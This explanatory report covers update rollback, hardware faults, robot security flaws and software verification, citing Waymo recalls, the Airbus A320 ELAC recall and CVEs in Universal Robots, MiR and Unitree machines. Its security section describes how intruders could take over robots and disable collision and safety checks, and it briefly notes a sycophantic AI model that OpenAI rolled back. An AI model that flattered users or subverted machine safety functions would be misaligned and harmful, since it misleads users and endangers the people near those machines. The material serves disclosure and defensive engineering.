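Rolling back an update means returning machines to the previous version. The developer has to keep that version and make sure it can still read any data or settings the new one has changed. The developer should also decide in advance which measurements will trigger a rollback. To roll back, the developer stops distributing the update, reinstalls the old version and checks that the machines are working normally.

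OpenAI could correct its model on computers it controlled. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. CrowdStrike withdrew its file much faster, but a computer that had crashed could not receive the correction. According to GeekWire, the published remedy was to start the computer in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the file. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the computers were back online. Rollback therefore works best if some part of the machine can still receive and install software when the rest has failed.

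Waymo issued a new version instead of returning to the software from before 20 August. Going back would have removed the school bus fault, but also any improvements from the new prediction method. Physical changes can make going back impossible. For example, a Universal Robots arm with redesigned joints needs software recent enough to support them. In other cases the old version is the best remedy available, as with the many Airbus jets that airlines returned to earlier software in late 2025.

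### Updating often or waiting

A company that updated less often would introduce fewer new faults and gather more evidence about each version, but its machines would keep known defects longer. When NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024, Waymo already knew that its cars sometimes hit gates and chains across the road, and was working on updates. The regulator cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December. The release that greatly reduced the problem began to reach cars on 7 November and took until 26 December to reach them all. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and records no injuries.

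The expected number of failures from delaying an update is roughly the known defect's failure rate multiplied by the miles the fleet drives in the meantime. The company has to weigh this against the chance that the update introduces a new defect, multiplied by that defect's failure rate and the miles driven before somebody notices and stops it. Staged release and quick rollback reduce the miles driven with a new defect, which makes frequent updates more reasonable. They help less when a failure is rare or when nobody is measuring it. Fixing a defect that could kill people may also justify an early release on thin evidence, but adding a convenience does not.

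Sometimes the company can avoid the choice by restricting what the machine does. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mph road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles under this interim remedy; the final remedy was still in development. Such a restriction preserves most of the earlier evidence because the cars now do only some of what they did before. Lifting it requires new evidence that the original problem is gone.

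In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It again limited where they could drive while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026), and resumed freeway service that summer. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed another recall, for which it did not yet have a remedy.

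## Equipment failure

A machine's constraints can also fail when nobody has changed its program, because its memory, processor, sensors, brakes and motors can wear out or malfunction. The approved software may then work from incorrect data, or give correct commands that the machine fails to carry out.

### Flipped bits

Computer memory holds each 0 or 1 as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit. A fast particle that hits the chip can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which engineers call a single-event upset. These particles come from the sun and, as cosmic rays, from outside the solar system. The hit usually leaves the chip undamaged, so the next value written to the same place will be stored correctly.

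The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a robot's program holds a speed cap of 0.5 metres per second as a 32-bit floating-point number, a common format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

In floating point, a speed cap of 0.5 metres per second has a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those eight bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the cap becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 metres per second.

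| Bit that flips | New cap (m/s) | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 | None that anyone could measure |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 | May move 50% faster |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1.0 | May move twice as fast |
| First bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10^38 | Has no speed limit |
| Sign | −0.5 | Stops, because every speed is above the cap |

Only one of the 32 possible flips removes the cap. Seven lower it or make it negative, and the other 24 raise it to at most 1 metre per second. A robot without its cap would behave normally until it was commanded to move at a dangerous speed, so its owner might not notice the fault for months. The program could reject any cap above 2 metres per second, but that check would miss a cap that had only doubled.

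Bit flips are common in aircraft. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian space-weather centre, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) reports that radiation at high altitude was then nearly ten times its normal level. The ordinary rate may therefore be about six errors per hour per gigabyte. A gigabyte contains 8 billion bits, so at that rate any particular bit would flip about once in 1.3 billion hours.

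At ground level the radiation is roughly 300 times weaker still. But if 100,000 robots ran day and night, each with 10,000 unprotected bits whose corruption would be dangerous, one of those bits would flip somewhere in the fleet about every 17 days. This estimate is rough because memory chips differ greatly in their sensitivity to radiation.

People can also induce such flips deliberately, as Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, showed for language models.

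### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can have a defect that makes it get certain calculations wrong without reporting an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few defective cores, the units of a processor that carry out instructions, per several thousand machines. One core made a mistake in encrypting data and the matching mistake in decrypting it, so the error appeared only when another core tried to decrypt the data. Repeating a calculation on the same core would not have exposed that fault.

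Engineers at Meta reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) that a processor core had calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as zero, when the whole-number part of the answer is 156. A program used the result as a file's size, treated the file as empty and lost its contents. A robot that made the same error when working out its stopping distance would calculate that distance as zero.

The chips that run neural networks have this problem too. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, and in one 54-day period it attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption. That is one case for about every 400 years of processor time. If robots' processors were equally reliable, a fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would have a case about every two weeks. This estimate is rough because robots use different chips and work them less hard, and because Meta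 could count only the errors it noticed.

### Sensors, brakes and motors

A limit that depends on a measurement is only as reliable as the sensor that takes it. Suppose a robot arm must stop if it presses on anything with a force above 100 newtons. If its force sensor drifts until it reads 30 newtons too low, the arm will press with up to 130 newtons, and its records will show that it never exceeded 100. A sensor that sticks at its last reading is worse, because the arm might then press as hard as its motors allow.

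The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the function repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The function did harm by applying its rule to false information, just as the ethical robot in the shell game would have misled the human if its input had been wrong. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and switches the function off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.

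Mechanical parts can fail to carry out a correct command. A worn brake may let a raised arm sink after the power goes off, and it lengthens the stopping distance that other safety limits depend on. A motor that has lost torque may drop a load it could once hold. Software can detect some of these failures by comparing the commanded movement with the measured one, if the motion sensor still works.

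### Injecting faults on purpose

Waiting for dangerous faults to occur naturally would take too long, so researchers introduce them on purpose, usually in simulation. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues injected faults at random into driverless-car software from NVIDIA and Baidu for several weeks and found none that endangered the car. They then built a statistical model to predict which faults would be dangerous in which traffic situations, and with it found 561 dangerous faults in under four hours.

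The random faults did little harm partly because a car recalculates its steering and braking many times a second, so a correct calculation soon replaces a wrong one. The same fault is dangerous when another car has just cut in and there is no room for even a brief mistake. A company that reported only the random trials would make the software look almost immune to faults, but the 561 cases give little indication of how often a car would encounter such a case on the road.

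In a project called MAVFI, Yu-Shun Hsiao and colleagues injected brief faults into the software of simulated drones. The programs that planned the route and controlled the flight were more vulnerable than those that interpreted camera images. An error in one image may have little effect because many more images follow, but an error in a planned route can send the drone the wrong way until it plans a new one.

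A bit flip in a network's stored weights lasts longer, because it affects every calculation until someone reloads the network. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Sanghyun Hong and colleagues studied such flips in 19 image-classification networks. In most of them, they found at least one weight in which flipping a single bit reduced the network's accuracy by more than 90%. They estimated that 40–50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%.

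These figures describe the worst bit in each weight. If each vulnerable weight had only one such bit out of 32, a random flip would do that much damage about 1.4% of the time. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a robot. A flip that left 99% of a robot's abilities intact could still damage the 1% that kept it from hitting people, and its average score on a performance test would hardly change.

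### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, which the research site NTSB Reports (2025) reprints.

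The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. According to the French investigation agency BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop probably happened during a switchover between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, in which technical staff used the flight data to identify the second ELAC as the cause. Mechanics replaced it.

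Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail might move by themselves forcefully enough to exceed the airframe's structural limits.

The European and American aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, issued emergency orders the same day. An airline had to return each ELAC on an affected aircraft to the earlier version, L103+, before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The airline could fly the aircraft without passengers up to three times to get it to a workshop.

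About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still awaited the change on 1 December, according to an Airbus (2025) update. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that most needed only a simple update from the cockpit, but that this was not true of about 1,000 older ones. EASA's order covers two forms of the computer, only one of which can load new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft under its order might need the change, at three hours of labour and $255 each. Rollback was quick and cheap because the old version was still available and regulators had already accepted it.

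The cause remains uncertain. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, who study space radiation at the University of Surrey, were puzzled that the radiation was called "intense". They write in *Expert comment* (2025) that radiation that day was normal for the altitude and that the big storm came only on 11 November. Normal radiation could still have flipped a bit, because cosmic rays, the cause proposed in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray*, arrive constantly and one particle can be enough. But no investigator has published a record of the flip.

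The NTSB described Airbus's finding as "a concern with ELAC software design" that might have contributed. It also sent components other than the ELACs to their manufacturers for examination. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and still called the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor. The new order lets airlines install later computers approved by Airbus as well as L103+, but still bans L104.

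Particles had been hitting these computers for years, so if a bit flip did cause the drop, the question is why L104 failed to contain it. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Dewi Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that L104 added a function whose results no other channel checked, and that the software did not keep enough spare copies of critical data. If he is right, an authorised update left the computer more vulnerable to faults. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, since the new version would behave correctly until a particle struck the wrong place. The return to L103+ doesn't settle the matter, because Airbus and the regulators cite only one such incident with L104, and a long spell without another could be luck.

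### Correcting errors and detecting crashes

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to the data, commonly eight for every 64 bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that a single flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit to flip back. With eight check bits, the memory can correct any single error in the 64 bits and detect, but not correct, any two.

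This protection ends when data leaves the memory. As Daniels points out, it does not cover bit flips inside the processor, such as those in the registers that hold the numbers it is working on. It does not help against a defective core either, because the memory will preserve any wrong answer the core produces.

Software can also protect against data corruption. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy disagreed with the other two, the program restored it. If a fault forces the same bits to zero in every copy, the inverted copy will no longer match the others. The program also counted the corruptions it found. Daniels would like to know the totals, because he suspects that bit flips occur quite often at cruising altitude.

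Some precautions against bit flips take only a few characters of code. A program that opens a valve for ten steps might stop when its counter equals 10. If a bit flip changes the counter from 9 to 13, the counter skips 10 and the valve stays open. A program that stops at "10 or more" would still close it. Aviation guidance that Daniels summarises advises programmers to avoid tests of equality, repeat important calculations, and rewrite hardware settings often in case one has changed.

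A watchdog timer is a separate counter that the main program must reset at regular intervals, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. The watchdog does not detect a program that calculates dangerous speeds but keeps resetting the counter.

### Majority voting

To catch wrong answers, engineers can give the same calculation to three computers and use the answer on which at least two agree. If each computer works with probability R and they fail independently, the chance that at least two work is

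R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99, the formula gives 0.9997, so three units that each fail 1% of the time make a system that fails about 0.03% of the time. The formula leaves out the voter, which compares the units' answers. If the voter failed 0.1% of the time, it would cause most of the system's failures.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the units fail independently. Suppose that 5% of each unit's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. These common-cause failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, and voting cannot prevent them. Each unit also fails independently with probability 0.95%, and these failures defeat the vote about 0.027% of the time. The system therefore fails about 0.08% of the time, more than two and a half times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

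As units become more reliable, common causes account for a larger share of system failures. If each unit failed only 0.01% of the time, and common causes still accounted for 5% of unit failures, they would cause more than 99% of the system's failures. With that 5% share, voting could never reduce failures by more than a factor of 20, however reliable the units were. The 5% is an assumed figure. Real shares are hard to measure because simultaneous failures are rare, and designers who have overlooked a shared cause will underestimate its share.

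If three redundant processors share firmware, a fault in it can make all three give the same wrong answer, which the voter will accept. Airbus tried to limit this risk in the original A320 by dividing flight control between two kinds of computer, made by different companies with different processors and software. This protects against a mistake in one design, but the manufacturer has two sets of software to maintain and test.

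Voting can also fail because of how the software handles a disagreement. In October 2008, the nose of a Qantas A330 dropped twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Ryden and Dyer call the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar". The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of three data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers compared all three units, and after a spike they relied on an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they used it. Investigators lacked the evidence to decide whether a particle had caused the unit's original fault.

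On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi dropped nearly 300 feet, and about 20 people were injured. According to Airbus's preliminary findings, reported in Outlook Business' *Airbus Probe Finds System Faults Behind Air India's Mid-Flight Altitude Drop* (2026), one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems failed and the other two followed about a second later. Some control surfaces stopped working for about four seconds. Three independent systems would almost never fail so close together by chance, but investigators have not established a common cause. Airbus has drawn attention to a pressure switch in the first system and asked for tests on all three.

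### When switching off is dangerous

A machine that detects a fault needs to enter a safe state. For an arm bolted to the floor, this usually means cutting the power. Springs clamp the brakes in each joint unless electricity holds the brakes open, so the arm stops and holds its position when the power fails. The main exception is when someone is trapped against the arm and needs a way to move it.

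An airliner can't safely shut down in flight, so it carries many spare computers. A two-legged robot has a similar problem. It stays upright by measuring its tilt and adjusting its joints many times a second, and if it loses power it falls. A 1.7-metre robot that toppled like a rigid rod from a five-degree lean would reach the ground in a little over a second, and its head would land at about 7 metres per second. With limp joints it would probably crumple and land less hard, but a 70-kilogram machine can injure someone either way. Anyone who presses a stop button on the robot's body is also standing where it may fall.

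IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard that the faulty Universal Robots software violated, defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A legged robot could use category 1 to kneel or sit before switching off. This would take a few seconds and require a working battery, motors, tilt sensor and balance program, any of which might be the part that had failed.

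Designers can reduce this dependence. A four-legged robot can crouch close to the ground, where a loss of power does little harm. A two-legged robot can have a second battery and a separate balance computer, though these add weight and expense. Otherwise, the factory can keep people farther away than the robot is tall, but this gives up much of the advantage of a machine built to work in human spaces.

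In 2025, ISO's robotics committee began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard intended to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that must keep balancing to stay upright. ISO standards typically take about three years to develop, which would put publication around 2028.

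## Unauthorised reprogramming of real robots

An intruder can choose the most dangerous change, repeat it on other machines and hide it from their owners, whereas radiation flips bits at random and most of the flips do no harm. Security researchers have taken control of factory arms, humanoids and robot vacuum cleaners, usually machines they had bought or borrowed for testing. There are far fewer public reports of attacks on robots in everyday use.

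*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that someone can use directly to gain access to a system and make it behave in undesirable ways. It also separates safety, which concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, from security, which keeps the surroundings from interfering with the robot.

In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro published *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. In a laboratory, they took over the main controller of an ABB robot arm, helped by weak checks on who was connecting. They could alter the settings that position the arm, so that it moved inaccurately and would make defective parts. They could also falsify the status shown on the operator's handheld panel, which might lead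 someone to approach a running robot believing it was safe. ABB corrected the flaws after the researchers reported them.

In the same year, the security consultancy IOActive tested more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots. It found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026).

### Data, movement and safety functions

An intruder may steal a robot's data, control its movement or disable its safety functions. Flaws found in 2020 in wheeled transport robots made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) illustrate all three. One flaw let anyone on the robot's network copy its stored data, including maps of the building (GCVE, 2020). Copying maps does not by itself let an intruder control where the robot goes.

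A second record (GCVE, 2020) describes a different flaw in MiR robots. The programs that run the robot exchange messages with one another, and the robot exposed this traffic to poorly secured wireless networks and open wired ones. An intruder who could send their own messages might be able to steer the robot.

The safety functions run on a separate small computer. According to a third record (GCVE, 2020), this computer still had its default password, which anyone could look up in a manual. An intruder could load an altered program that no longer stopped the robot when an object came too close. The robot would navigate as usual, so its owner would probably not notice the change until the robot hit something. Changing the password would remove this vulnerability.

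An intruder who steals data or steers the robot doesn't necessarily disable its safety functions. A separate safety computer that reads the laser scanner and can stop the wheels will still do so when an intruder is driving. A MiR robot with an altered safety program could also injure someone on its normal route, even with nobody steering it. But if collision detection runs on the same computer as the movement program, an intruder who takes over that computer may control both.

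Even when a robot's safety functions work, an attacker can still make it move in ways that injure people. A force limit that protects people from an empty robot arm gives little protection if the arm is holding a blade.

### The Universal Robots flaw

In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed a vulnerability in PolyScope 5, the software that controls many of its arms. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty had found it. The vulnerability, listed as CVE-2026-8153 in the CVE catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, affects every version before 5.25.1.

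Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in the Dashboard Server, a service through which other computers can control the robot. The service required no login and passed the text it received to the operating system without filtering out commands. An intruder who could reach the service over the network could therefore run programs on the robot's operating system and compromise its controller.

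That would probably be enough to move the arm, although the company describes no test of this. It also doesn't say whether the intruder could change the safety functions. Those have their own firmware on Universal Robots' arms, so an intruder who controls the operating system may not control them.

The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10. The score combines 3.9 for how easy the flaw is to exploit with 5.9 for its effects on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (GCVE, 2026). Both are the highest possible values for a flaw whose direct effects stay within one system. The formula does not include physical injury, so a similar flaw in an office printer could also score 9.8.

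An intruder can exploit the flaw only if the owner has switched the service on and the intruder can reach it. Universal Robots does not design its arms for direct access from the internet, and company firewalls usually prevent it, so an intruder would most likely reach the service through another computer on the factory's network.

Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, but installing it may require a factory to repeat its safety tests. In the meantime, Universal Robots advises customers to isolate the robot from business networks, restrict the service to trusted computers, or turn it off if they don't use it. Rolling back from 5.25.1 would restore the vulnerability.

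### Unitree's humanoids

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth process for setting up Wi-Fi on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaws gave a nearby intruder complete access to four models, including the G1, a humanoid that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Makris and Finisterre also warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

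Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update (Pandaily, 2025). A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) relayed a press report that independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware patch.

Another weakness was in the firmware updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how poor management of cryptographic keys could let someone alter Unitree firmware and have the robots still accept it. When the entry appeared in February, there was no publicly documented way to install such firmware without the owner's knowledge, but that does little to prevent owners from removing limits on their own robots.

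On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two further flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 line. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, gives the first a severity of 8.7 and says that anyone on a neighbouring network can exploit it without a login. The second can be exploited from within Bluetooth range without pairing, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. Both records cover firmware up to version 1.5.2. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) scores the second flaw at 7.5 and notes that it is not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

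Each flaw gave Laflamme full administrative control of the computer that runs the robot's movement (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). He said that an intruder could replace the robot's AI models and "disable collision detection and other safety checks", according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). This is plausible if those checks run on the computer he controlled, but the CVE records and press accounts report no test in which he switched them off.

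### Whether one robot could infect many

Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. Whether such an attack spreads further depends on how many others each compromised robot infects, on average, before someone repairs it. If each comes within range of four vulnerable robots and succeeds against 20% of them, the average is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. At 50%, the average is 2, and the number of new infections doubles at each step until few vulnerable robots remain nearby. His test was too limited to give a realistic value for either the number of robots within range or the success rate.

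Unitree has since closed the route Laflamme used. Its cloud service had been giving a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The company added that check in July 2026, before the disclosure. Paganini reports that it also paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward and that he praised its cooperation. An intruder now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier, which should make it much harder for an attack to spread between owners. But if a warehouse registers all its robots to one account, someone who steals that account could still obtain all their keys.

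On 28 August, The Hacker News could not identify any firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as fixed. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not checked this himself, so owners have no independent confirmation that the update works.

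### Vacuum cleaners and robot dogs

A mistake on a company's servers can expose all its customers' robots at once. A researcher known as tokay0 found that SharkNinja had allowed the digital certificate in any of its connected Shark vacuum cleaners to be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On suitable models he could also see the camera's live video, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

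In 24 hours he saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million machines in one region, and about 674,000 of them sent a reply associated with the command feature. He did not take control of them, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. Universal Robots cannot protect its customers this way, because the faulty code is on each robot.

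Spain's INCIBE has also warned of flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. In version 5.5.0 of its controller app, one flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it, watch its cameras, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another lets an intruder on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. If the operator's stop command uses the same connection, this flaw blocks that safety function too. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix when published, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported.

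### Counting known flaws

On 2 December 2026, a group with ties to DEF CON, a conference for hackers, opened a public database of known flaws in robots and drones and in the AI software they use. The group calls itself the Robotic Hacking Community. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported these counts from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
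| An intruder can attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| An intruder must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed | 0.7% |
| An intruder can attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 specific to robots | 65.5% |
| The group confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 specific to robots | 49.8% |
| The flaw could have serious physical safety effects | 81 of 255 specific to robots | 31.8% |

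The last row reflects the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of 81 demonstrated dangerous attacks. Even so, the group left about two-thirds of the robot flaws out of that category, which fits the distinction between breaking into a robot and defeating its safety functions.

The share of flaws with a confirmed fix is probably lower than the share companies have actually repaired, since a company may fix a flaw without announcing it. The figure for AI software was 90%.

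The table also counts each flaw once, whether it affects a handful of research robots or hundreds of thousands of vacuum cleaners, so it can't show what proportion of robots in use are vulnerable. It can't show which makers are least secure either, because researchers tend to test robots they can afford. Unitree's robots have several published flaws, perhaps partly because many people have examined them.

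The security company VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers organise the Robotic Hacking Village, according to the event's page on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne sells security, so it has an interest in showing that robots need it, but the database is open and others can check the individual records.

### Attacks outside tests

In October 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in homes in several American cities that May, driven them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. A vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a factory arm.

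Reports conflict on whether attackers have exploited the Universal Robots flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when the flaw became public. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) describes exploitation in the wild as confirmed. But OffSeq (2026), which tracks reports of attacks, had found no source for exploitation by 30 October, and its own sensors had recorded no attack traffic. Positive Technologies' claim is therefore weak evidence of a real attack. Sensors on the open internet could still miss an intruder already inside a factory's network.

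Press coverage can overstate the danger. The headline of TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* (2026) described industrial robots as "targeted by malware", though the article was about the discovery of the vulnerability. On 12 October, a forecast in the GCVE record put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 3%, which was higher than the forecasts for about 87% of vulnerabilities.

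Published research overstates how easily robots can be attacked, because researchers who fail to break into a robot seldom write a paper about it. Victims' reports understate how often attacks succeed, because a factory may keep an attack quiet to protect its reputation or mistake it for a faulty sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful attack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none of 28 attacks became public would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, so a lack of public reports could not rule out two dozen attacks. Nobody has measured the real chance of an attack becoming public, but legal duties to report exploited flaws may eventually make it possible to estimate.

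## Verifying which software a machine is running

Manufacturers use hashes and digital signatures to verify a robot's software because they need evidence that an intruder cannot fake. Watching the robot work may not reveal that an intruder has altered its safety program, and the version number on its screen doesn't help because altered software can display any number.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, produces 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

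There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. But nobody has published two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding a file that matches a given hash by random trial would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number. Engineers therefore treat two files with the same SHA-256 hash as identical.

A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from. An intruder who replaces an update on a company's server can replace the published hash too. To guard against this, the company generates two linked numbers, keeping one secret as the private key and putting the other, the public key, in every robot. The company uses the private key to calculate a signature from the update's hash, and the robot uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, or to make a valid signature without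 the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, though the key may have been stolen.

### From the developer's build to the running robot

Suppose a company fixes the braking software of its warehouse robots and calls the result version 42. A build computer turns the source code into an image, the file that the robots will install. An engineer then signs metadata, a short description that lists the image's name, length, hash, version number and compatible hardware.

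A robot downloads the metadata and checks the signature and version number. It then downloads the image, stopping at the length listed in the metadata so that an attacker cannot fill its storage with an endless file. Finally, it hashes the image and compares the result with the signed hash.

Uptane, a standard for updating software in road vehicles, requires each computer in a vehicle to make similar checks before it installs an image. The computer also confirms that the image is meant for its type of hardware. The standard suggests keeping a backup in case the installation fails. Afterwards, the computer sends a signed report of what it has installed and any attack it detected.

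These checks happen only once, and someone could later alter the software on the robot's disk. Secure boot repeats the signature check at every start-up, along the chain from the root of trust to the bootloader, the operating system and the control program. If the control program no longer matches its signature, the robot does not run it.

### Measured boot

Secure boot happens inside the robot, where nobody else can see the result. Measured boot leaves a record that others can examine. It uses a security chip, commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), with registers that software cannot simply overwrite. In TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation for a widely used kind of start-up firmware, this formula is the only way to change a register:

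new register = H(old register ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. If the register starts at zero and the robot loads a bootloader, an operating system and a control program, its values are:

r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(bootloader))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(operating system))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(control program))

Suppose an intruder alters the operating system. Its hash changes, so r₂ changes. The control program is the same, but r₃ also changes because it depends on r₂. Loading the same components in a different order would change the final value too.

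The altered operating system cannot erase this evidence, because the bootloader measured the system before it ran. The system can add more measurements, but to hide the alteration it would have to find one that returned the register to the expected value, which would again take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the one-way hash prevents anyone from removing a measurement.

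A register value is hard to interpret by itself, according to *TPM Event Log* in the Linux kernel documentation. If a robot loads six programs and each has four approved versions, there are 4,096 (4⁶) acceptable final values. The firmware therefore also keeps a log of each component's hash. An inspector repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the register, and checks each entry against a list of only 24 approved hashes. If an intruder has edited the log, the result won't match the register.

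Unlike secure boot, measured boot doesn't stop altered software from running, so it helps only if someone examines the measurements. It also depends on the first code that runs being trustworthy, since a TPM records whatever measurements other components send it.

### Attestation

In remote attestation, a separate computer called the verifier sends the robot a random number it has never used before. The robot's security chip signs the register value together with this number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then checks the signature, the number and the register value. Without the random number, an intruder could record a good report, alter the robot and send the old report again.

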